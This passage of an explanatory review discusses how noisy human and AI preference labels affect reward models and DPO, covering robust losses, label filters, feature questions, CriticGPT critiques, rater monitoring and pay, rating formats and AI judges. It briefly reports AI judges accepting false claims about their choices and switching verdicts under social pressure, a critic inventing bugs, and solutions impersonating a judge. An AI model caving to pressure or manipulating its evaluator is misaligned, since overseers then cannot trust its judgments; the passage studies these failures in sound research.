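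The worst case was HalfCheetah with 40% hybrid errors based on distance, where RIME's average score was 0.04, compared with 280 for PEBBLE and 240 for RUNE. RIME scored 309 with the same number of uniform errors, so the pattern of errors caused the failure. The hybrid errors occur where the reward model barely distinguishes between two clips. A wrong label there doesn't contradict a confident prediction, so the filter has no basis for rejecting it.

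Feature-size errors could have the opposite effect. On Walker with 30% feature-size errors, RIME scored 625 and PEBBLE scored 209. With uniform errors, RIME scored 363. Li and colleagues suggest that RIME's filter can recognise errors more easily when they all involve large torques. Small differences in these results mean little because each average comes from five runs that often varied widely.

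Reversing labels on similar clips did relatively little harm in some settings. With 40% similarity errors based on raw distance, RIME scored 360 on Walker, against 120 with uniform errors. The researchers explain that similar clips usually have similar true rewards, so misordering them matters less. This result fits the Bradley–Terry arithmetic better than Wu's result for close pairs does, but it isn't conclusive, because uncertainty errors also affect close pairs and were very damaging on HalfCheetah.

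In a pole-balancing task, Li and colleagues also used an image-interpreting AI model as the rater. The rater got 45.8% of comparisons wrong, mostly between very similar images, but the system trained on its labels still reached a final score of −201, compared with −2,237 for uniform errors at the same rate (closer to zero is better). With a larger AI rater that was wrong only 7% of the time, however, uniform errors gave the better result. The error rate alone is therefore not enough to predict how much wrong labels will harm learning.

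### Correcting for a known flip rate

If a developer knows the flip rate and it is the same for every pair, they can reverse the earlier formula to work out what people really prefer. When 74% of labels favour A and the flip rate e is 0.2, the share who really prefer A is (0.74 − 0.2)/0.6, or 90%.

Robust DPO, or rDPO, builds this correction into training. Let L be the loss, or penalty, for the label as recorded, and L′ the loss if the label were reversed. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the corrected loss as

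((1 − e) × L − e × L′) / (1 − 2e)

The correction works on average. The recorded label is right with probability 1 − e and reversed with probability e. When it is reversed, L and L′ swap places. Averaging over the two cases cancels the loss for the wrong label and leaves exactly the loss for the right one.

The correction gets less reliable as e grows. At a flip rate of 20%, it multiplies L by 1.33 and L′ by −0.33. At 40% the weights are 3 and −2, so a few unlucky labels can have a large effect, and at 50% the formula divides by zero. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* says flip rates of 5–20% cover most real annotation noise, but this may be optimistic given the agreement figures for HH-RLHF.

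A gentler method, conservative DPO (cDPO), minimises (1 − e) × L + e × L′. This prevents overconfidence in any single label, but it doesn't restore the lost score gap.

Both methods use one flip rate for all pairs, so they can strengthen an error that most raters share. Suppose 70% of raters wrongly prefer a confident false answer to an accurate one. Correcting for a 20% flip rate lowers the accurate answer's share of labels from 30% to (0.3 − 0.2)/0.6, or about 17%, which raises the false answer's share from 70% to about 83%.

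### Estimating a flip rate for each pair

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, let the flip rate depend on the pair. If the model gives the recorded choice a probability p and the estimated chance of a flip is ε, their loss is

−ln((1 − ε) × p + ε × (1 − p))

When ε is 0, this is ordinary DPO. As ε rises towards 0.5, the label has less influence, and at 0.5 it has none. Above 0.5, training pushes the model towards the answer the rater rejected.

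A small logistic regression estimates ε from the two answers' lengths, the probabilities the language model assigns them, and the scores it currently gives them. For each measure, the regression uses the average across the two answers and the difference between them. After a warm-up period, which the researchers found important, training alternates between the regression and the language model.

To test the method, the researchers reversed labels according to a simulated pattern. The table shows how often a model with 1 billion parameters ranked the right answer higher on test pairs from the AI-labelled UltraFeedback dataset.

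| Training method | No added flips | 20% flips | 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 68.2% | 58.6% | 51.9% |
| cDPO | 67.2% | 59.0% | 53.9% |
| rDPO | 70.1% | 61.7% | 47.7% |
| Flip rate estimated for each pair | 73.1% | 69.8% | 70.8% |

The methods that assume a single flip rate for all pairs did little better than ordinary DPO, and one of them, rDPO, did worse when 40% of the labels were flipped. The new method, which estimates a rate for each pair, almost eliminated the damage from flipped labels. Its advantage was smaller when another AI compared the models' written answers with those of the starting model. With 40% of the labels flipped, the new method won 69.8% of these comparisons and ordinary DPO won 64.4%. Without added flips, the two performed almost equally.

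This test favoured the method, however, because the simulated flips came from a logistic function of the kinds of features that the method uses to detect them. Xu and colleagues tried to make the test harder by letting the method use only length, but its estimates still had a correlation of 0.94 with the true flip probabilities. Nobody knows whether human errors also follow a simple logistic function.

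As with a confident tone, we can't tell from the labels alone whether people prefer an answer or keep choosing it by mistake. If 26% of labels favour A, perhaps 26% of people prefer it and nobody made an error, or perhaps 90% prefer it and 80% of the labels were flipped. With this method, we can distinguish these explanations only by assuming that flips depend on a few simple features.

The paper's guarantees don't remove this difficulty. One theorem shows that if the flip probabilities are correct, the method finds the same best model as it would with error-free labels. Another shows that if the model already predicts true preferences, the regression finds the correct flip probabilities. In practice the developer has neither and must hope that the two improve together.

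### When the filter believes the error

Other methods try to find the wrong labels and remove them. Filtered DPO, as *PORT* (2026) describes it, scores each pair with an existing reward model and drops pairs whose margin is too small. *PORT* warns that this brings back the risk that the reward model generalises wrongly. Many filters rely on the tendency of neural networks to learn general patterns before they memorise individual exceptions. A label that contradicts the model early in training is therefore more likely to be a mistake.

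In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared 15 existing methods for handling noisy labels on three datasets with simulated errors. All 15 had a lower squared error than ordinary training, and the researchers' own method did best. It compares each label with the model's predictions for similar answers and leaves out a chosen share of the labels, starting with those that fit worst. On one safety dataset, it reduced the squared error from 0.089 to 0.057.

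Pan and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes correct labels are more consistent than wrong ones. They say this assumption might fail in adversarial cases, where errors follow patterns similar to those of correct labels. Errors can also be consistent without an adversary. If most raters trust a confident tone, their mistakes form a general pattern that the model can learn early.

A label that a filter flags may still be correct. Pan and colleagues used a program called Cleanlab to look for suspicious labels and estimated a noise rate of 39% for HH-RLHF. Their count of 321,600 samples is exactly twice the number of training pairs, which suggests that they treated each response separately. A rater who picks the better of two poor responses hasn't made a mistake, but a program that checks only the chosen response may flag the label.

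In *Learning Where It Matters*, Cho, Kim and Kim (2026) trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on HH-RLHF after flipping labels to favour shorter answers. Once the flip rate reached 20%, Dr.DPO, which is meant to be robust because it reduces the influence of suspected errors, did worse than ordinary DPO. Their own method did better by giving less weight to pairs whose margin falls sharply when the model changes slightly. It was still a weak detector of errors. In a test with 20% random flips, only 30.1% of the labels in its lowest-weighted fifth were wrong.

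Filters can also remove honest minority choices. In the example where 90% of people prefer A and 20% of labels flip, 26% of labels favour B. Flips account for 18 of those 26 percentage points, but the other 8 come from people who preferred B.

The problem is worse when raters share an error. The raters described earlier check 30% of pairs and otherwise choose the more confident answer, which is wrong on 28% of pairs. About 20% of their labels are wrong. On the pairs where the confident answer is wrong, 70% of labels favour it, so a reward model trained on them will probably favour it too. If it does, a filter that drops every label that differs from the model's choice would keep all the wrong labels and drop the correct ones from raters who had checked those pairs. The error rate among the remaining labels would rise to about 21%, and none of them would favour the correct answer on those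 pairs. If the filter reversed the labels instead of dropping them, the error rate would be 28%, the same as if nobody had checked any pairs.

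## Changing how labels are collected: four remedies that have been tested

Noise-robust training starts once the labels exist, so it can't supply a check that no rater made. Developers can also change how labels are collected by asking raters different questions, giving them help, checking and paying them differently, or replacing them with AI judges.

### Asking about features

A choice between two outputs doesn't show which of their many differences led to it. Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, added questions about individual features and tested this approach with a game about picking tasty mushrooms. Each mushroom had six features, such as colour, smell and weight, and its tastiness was a weighted sum of all six.

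The researchers compared three kinds of question. In the first, raters said only which of two mushrooms was better. In the second, they also said which mushroom was better on each feature. In the third, they did both and described in their own words the features that mattered.

The description also indicates which features don't matter. If a rater prefers mushroom A for its colour and mentions nothing else, they should still prefer it if the two mushrooms' weights are swapped. The developer can add the altered pair to the data with the same label. With five unmentioned features, there are 2⁵ = 32 ways to choose which to swap, including none, so one answer provides up to 31 extra pairs. With three unmentioned features, it provides up to seven. The method should therefore help most when only a few features matter, as it did in the researchers' simulations.

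They then recruited 36 people through Prolific, 12 for each kind of question, and each person answered 30 questions. The researchers trained reward models on the answers and measured accuracy as the probability each model gave to the truly best mushroom. The models trained on the fullest answers became accurate with fewer comparisons, again especially when few features mattered.

The effort results are harder to interpret. People who answered feature questions without giving descriptions took longer than those who only compared mushrooms (p = 0.03) and were more frustrated (p = 0.01). Those who also wrote descriptions showed no significant increase in time or frustration, even though they apparently had more to do. With 12 people per group, this pattern could easily be due to chance, and the study could have missed a real increase in effort.

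A more serious limitation is that Peng and colleagues gave participants the formula for tastiness, so participants didn't have to work out which features mattered. The study therefore shows that feature questions extract more information from each comparison, but not that they help raters notice more. The researchers also acknowledge that swapping a single feature, such as toxicity, between two texts may be difficult. They tested the method on flight bookings, using real people's written descriptions, and it again beat plain comparisons. But each flight was a list of eight features, which is much simpler than an essay.

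Asking people about accuracy helps only if it makes them check. In Hosking and colleagues' study of language model outputs, asking about specific errors made overall scores track those errors better, but it also led people to report errors that weren't there.

Suppose asking about accuracy led the earlier rater, who checks 30% of pairs and otherwise goes by tone, to check 60%. Their error rate would fall from about 20% to about 11%. Adding raters would also start to help, because most of them would now have checked any given misleading pair. A majority vote of five raters would be wrong on about 9% of pairs, and a majority vote of 25 would be wrong on about 4%.

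Feature questions therefore address overlooked features. They can't supply missing information, and the extra work might make fatigue worse.

### Giving raters a critique

A developer can point raters to possible flaws instead of asking them to look harder. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a model called CriticGPT to do this for OpenAI. It reads a question and an answer, quotes passages from the answer and comments on what might be wrong with them.

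Training a critic with human feedback has the same problem, because raters may not be able to tell whether a critique is right. The researchers therefore had contractors insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and describe each one. When the contractors compared critiques of the code, they knew of at least one bug that a good critique should mention. The researchers trained a reward model on these comparisons, then trained CriticGPT to score highly on it.

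Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time for bugs that ChatGPT had produced itself, and over 80% of the time for inserted bugs. CriticGPT also caught many more of the inserted bugs than the human reviewers did. The reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each critique, so the tight time limits of other labelling work don't explain the gap. McAleese and colleagues attribute it mainly to people writing shorter reviews, and to a lesser extent to gaps in their knowledge and the difficulty of some bugs.

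However, CriticGPT also invented bugs. Longer critiques caught more real problems but contained more false ones, and the researchers didn't know which balance would be best for labelling. People who started from CriticGPT's critique often deleted some of its comments and occasionally added their own. The edited critiques were more thorough than those people wrote alone, but contained more invented bugs and trivial complaints. They contained fewer of these than critiques by CriticGPT alone.

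The researchers also ran a version of CriticGPT on answers from ChatGPT training data that a rater had called "flawless", most of them unrelated to code. When it reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer with the critique in view. In 24% of these cases, the contractor agreed that the answer had a problem serious enough to lower its rating substantially. In a separate test without critiques, a second rater gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers.

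These figures aren't directly comparable, because the 24% covers only the answers that the critic flagged. If it had flagged a quarter of all answers, 24% of those would be 6% of the total, the same share that a second rater found unaided. Some contractors may also have believed a false criticism. Even so, the critic could help a developer decide which answers to recheck.

McAleese and colleagues assumed that catching more bugs would lead to better labels and a better system, but testing this was too expensive. They warned that critics may introduce consistent biases of their own. These biases could affect every label for a pair, because everyone who labels it may see the same critique.

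Suppose each rater is wrong on 30% of pairs without help, and all the errors are independent. A critique halves this to 15%, but on 10% of pairs it misleads everyone, and the remaining errors are independent:

| Share of pairs labelled wrongly | Without critiques | With critiques |
|---|---|---|
| One rater | 30% | 15% |
| Majority of five | 16% | 10% |
| Majority of 25 | 2% | 10% |

The critique makes individual labels more accurate but makes the majority vote of 25 labels much less accurate. A reward model also averages over many labels, so a developer who measured only the accuracy of individual labels could adopt a critic that harms training. Giving different raters critiques from different models might help, if the models don't invent the same flaws.

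This experiment is now two years old, and CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, reviewed only short snippets of code. Stronger critics presumably catch more errors, but their false criticisms may also be more convincing. These might persuade hurried raters as easily as the false arguments in Wen and colleagues' experiment did. In more recent work by Kenton and colleagues, critiques only slowed the decline in an AI judge's accuracy.

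Critiques mainly address overlooked features. They could also help with missing information if the critic sees more than the rater does. In the CUDA example, a critic that reads the assistant's commands could point out that one of them discards error messages, even though the log looks normal. The rater would then have that information directly, so the developer would not have to model what the rater believes about a silent log.

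### Checking raters and paying for quality

Neither feature questions nor critiques help much if a rater has stopped paying attention. A developer can detect this by having an expert relabel some pairs, or by secretly showing the rater some pairs twice. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, worked out how much each method reveals and how to base raters' pay on the results.

In their model, a rater treats each pair carefully with probability η and otherwise flips a coin. The developer wants to estimate η. Let p be the probability that a careful rater chooses the first response, and p_e the same probability for the expert. If every pair has the same p and p_e, the rater and the expert agree with probability

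½ + 2η × (p − ½) × (p_e − ½)

When a careful rater and an expert would each choose the first response 60% of the time, they agree on 52% of pairs. A rater who is careful only 80% of the time agrees with the expert on 51.6%. The expert's labels barely help to tell these raters apart, because even two careful people often differ on close pairs.

With hidden repeats, the agreement rate is instead

½ + η × (1 − δ)/2

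where δ/2 is the chance that a careful rater changes their answer. If δ is 0.1, the always careful rater repeats 95% of their labels and the other rater 86%. To tell them apart with a 5% chance of error in either direction, the developer needs about 110 repeats. Using the expert's agreement rate, they would need roughly 170,000 labels.

Real datasets contain clearer pairs than this. On three of the four datasets Liu and colleagues examined, even an ideal test would need 100 to 500 expert-checked labels per rater. They point out that if a rater produces 1,000 labels a week, a company that can afford this much checking might as well have the experts do the labelling.

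The case for repeats depends on careful raters being consistent. The main simulations of pay use a δ of 0.02, so a careful rater repeats 99% of their labels. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people repeated only 68% of theirs, and a rate that low can't show whether a rater is lazy or just has no settled preference despite being careful.

Shared errors are an even bigger problem, because the model treats every careless label as a coin flip. A rater who always picks the more confident answer is careless but will repeat every label. A rater who also checks a random 30% of pairs will repeat only about 88%. Misleading pairs make up 28% of the total, and the second rater's two labels match on only 58% of them, because they sometimes check and sometimes don't. This rater is more accurate but looks less reliable, so a bonus for consistency would reward them for giving up the checks.

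An expert who verifies the facts would catch a rater who judges only by tone, because that rater agrees with the correct label just 72% of the time. The problem would stay hidden if the expert also judged by tone, or if ordinary raters who all judge by tone were compared with each other. The developer therefore needs some pairs with verified answers, including pairs in which the wrong answer sounds more confident.

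### A bonus or a sliding scale

Liu and colleagues also compared two ways of paying raters. A bonus scheme provides a base salary plus a fixed bonus if enough of a rater's checked labels pass, while linear pay rises steadily with the share that pass.

Both schemes fall short of what a developer could achieve by observing each rater's care directly, because luck affects how many checked labels pass and raters who dislike risk need extra money to accept uncertain pay. Checking more labels reduces the role of luck. With n checked labels, the shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/n with linear pay, but only to 1/√(n log n) with a bonus. Going from 100 checks to 400 cuts the shortfall to 25% of its original size with linear pay and to about 44% with a bonus.

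A bonus depends more on luck because a small difference in the number of passes can decide whether a rater gets all of it or none. The rater therefore aims somewhat above the threshold but may still miss it. If raters didn't mind risk, linear pay would work perfectly no matter how few labels the developer checked.

These results come from mathematics and simulation, not from a trial with paid raters. If preference raters respond to a stricter standard as Hata and colleagues' workers did, monitoring may work mostly by losing inattentive raters rather than by making them more careful.

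Monitoring addresses fatigue and drift, as long as the checks continue throughout the work and compare labels from different sessions. It doesn't help with missing information, and it catches overlooked features only if someone has verified the answers.

### Single ratings against pairwise choices

A developer might also try to get steadier labels by changing the format. Many projects ask raters to choose between two responses because they believe this is more reliable than scoring each one. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, tested this belief on 720 pairs from HH-RLHF. Their 33 raters, students on a graduate computer science course, labelled the same pairs in both formats at different times. Two students labelled each pair.

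In one format, annotators scored each response from 1 to 5. In the other, they chose the better of two responses, or neither, and said how large the difference was. The researchers turned the scores from the first format into choices by comparing the two responses' scores.

| Comparison between two raters | Single ratings | Pairwise choices |
|---|---|---|
| Gave the same verdict | 54% | 59% |
| Favoured opposite responses | 14% | 19% |
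| Weighted kappa for the verdict | 0.38 | 0.40 |

Pairwise choices produced more matching verdicts but also more direct contradictions, probably because single ratings lead to more ties. Dsouza and Kovatchev found no evidence that pairwise data is higher quality. But they measured quality only by agreement, so the study can't show which format is more accurate.

Students also often judged the same pair differently in the two formats. A student's two verdicts matched 60% of the time, hardly more often than the verdicts of two different people using pairwise choices. The corresponding kappa was somewhat higher, at 0.50.

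The pairs that caused the strongest disagreement in one format overlapped by only about 25% with those that did so in the other. The researchers take this as a sign that difficulty depends more on the design of the task than on the pair. But random error could also produce a low overlap, since raters who make random mistakes will disagree about different pairs each time. If the students had repeated one format, the researchers could have estimated how much of the change came from the format itself.

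Asking for both formats didn't produce clearer data either. Combining all four labels for each pair left overall agreement almost unchanged. A developer can reasonably choose a format for its cost or convenience, but shouldn't expect that choice to fix fatigue, drift or overlooked features.

### Replacing raters with AI judges

An AI judge doesn't get tired, and a fixed version of a model shouldn't change its standard over a long project. Wu tested whether AI judges are also more reliable than people when someone misrepresents their choices.

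He had 15 models from eight providers compare 200 pairs from HH-RLHF and explain each choice. In the next message, he calmly told the model that it had preferred the other response and asked it to say more about why that one was better. Nine models accepted the false claim at most 1.5% of the time. The other six accepted it 4.1% to 33.0% of the time.

This looks much better than the 91% of swaps that went undetected in his experiment with people, but the tasks were quite different. The models could reread their earlier answer and both responses in the conversation instead of relying on memory.

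Wu then had the models give their choice without reasons in the first message. Four of the 15 accepted the false claim significantly more often. The largest increase he highlights was for DeepSeek-R1, from 1.5% to 51.7%, even though its one-letter answer was still in the conversation. Six still rejected the claim almost every time, so not all AI judges have this weakness.

Social pressure had a much broader effect. Wu described the model's choice correctly but said he thought the other response was much better and asked the model to reconsider. The median model switched 91.4% of the time. This figure covers 13 models, because a coding error had combined the pressure with the false claim for the other two. Wu always opposed the original choice and gave no reason that could have made reconsidering sensible.

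He also reports that models accepted the false claim more readily when their original preference was weak. However, he counted a preference as weak whenever it disagreed with the human label in HH-RLHF, which doesn't measure how sure the model was. Those labels are noisy, so many of these "weak" preferences may have been firm and correct.

In ordinary labelling, a developer can send each pair to the judge once, with a neutral prompt, and nobody disputes the verdict. The text being judged can still put pressure on the judge, as could the solutions that impersonated the judge in Kenton and colleagues' experiment.

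AI judges also make mistakes that depend on what they are comparing. Li and colleagues used AI models to rate the movements of simulated robots, and conclude that the models' errors strongly resemble errors tied to particular features, such as the similarity of two clips. They also suggest that language models favour features that are easy to perceive over those that matter for the task, but they assumed this rather than demonstrated it, and their experiments didn't involve judging text. The preferences for Markdown and for the second response that other researchers found are more direct evidence for text.

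Dsouza and Kovatchev found that language models agreed with one another more than people did, which they suggest may reflect a shared bias or a lack of diversity. The models' judgments correlated moderately with human choices about which response was better, but agreed poorly with people about how much better it was.

Replacing people with a model judge therefore removes fatigue and reduces gradual drift, although switching to a new version of the judge could change the standard for every label at once. It helps with missing information only if the judge is given more information than a person would be. Whether it helps with overlooked features depends on the judge. A strong model may catch a false date that a hurried person misses, but if it also favors a confident tone, that bias will affect all its labels. A developer can cancel a known preference for the second response by showing the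 judge each pair in both orders, but has no simple fix for a bias that nobody has identified.
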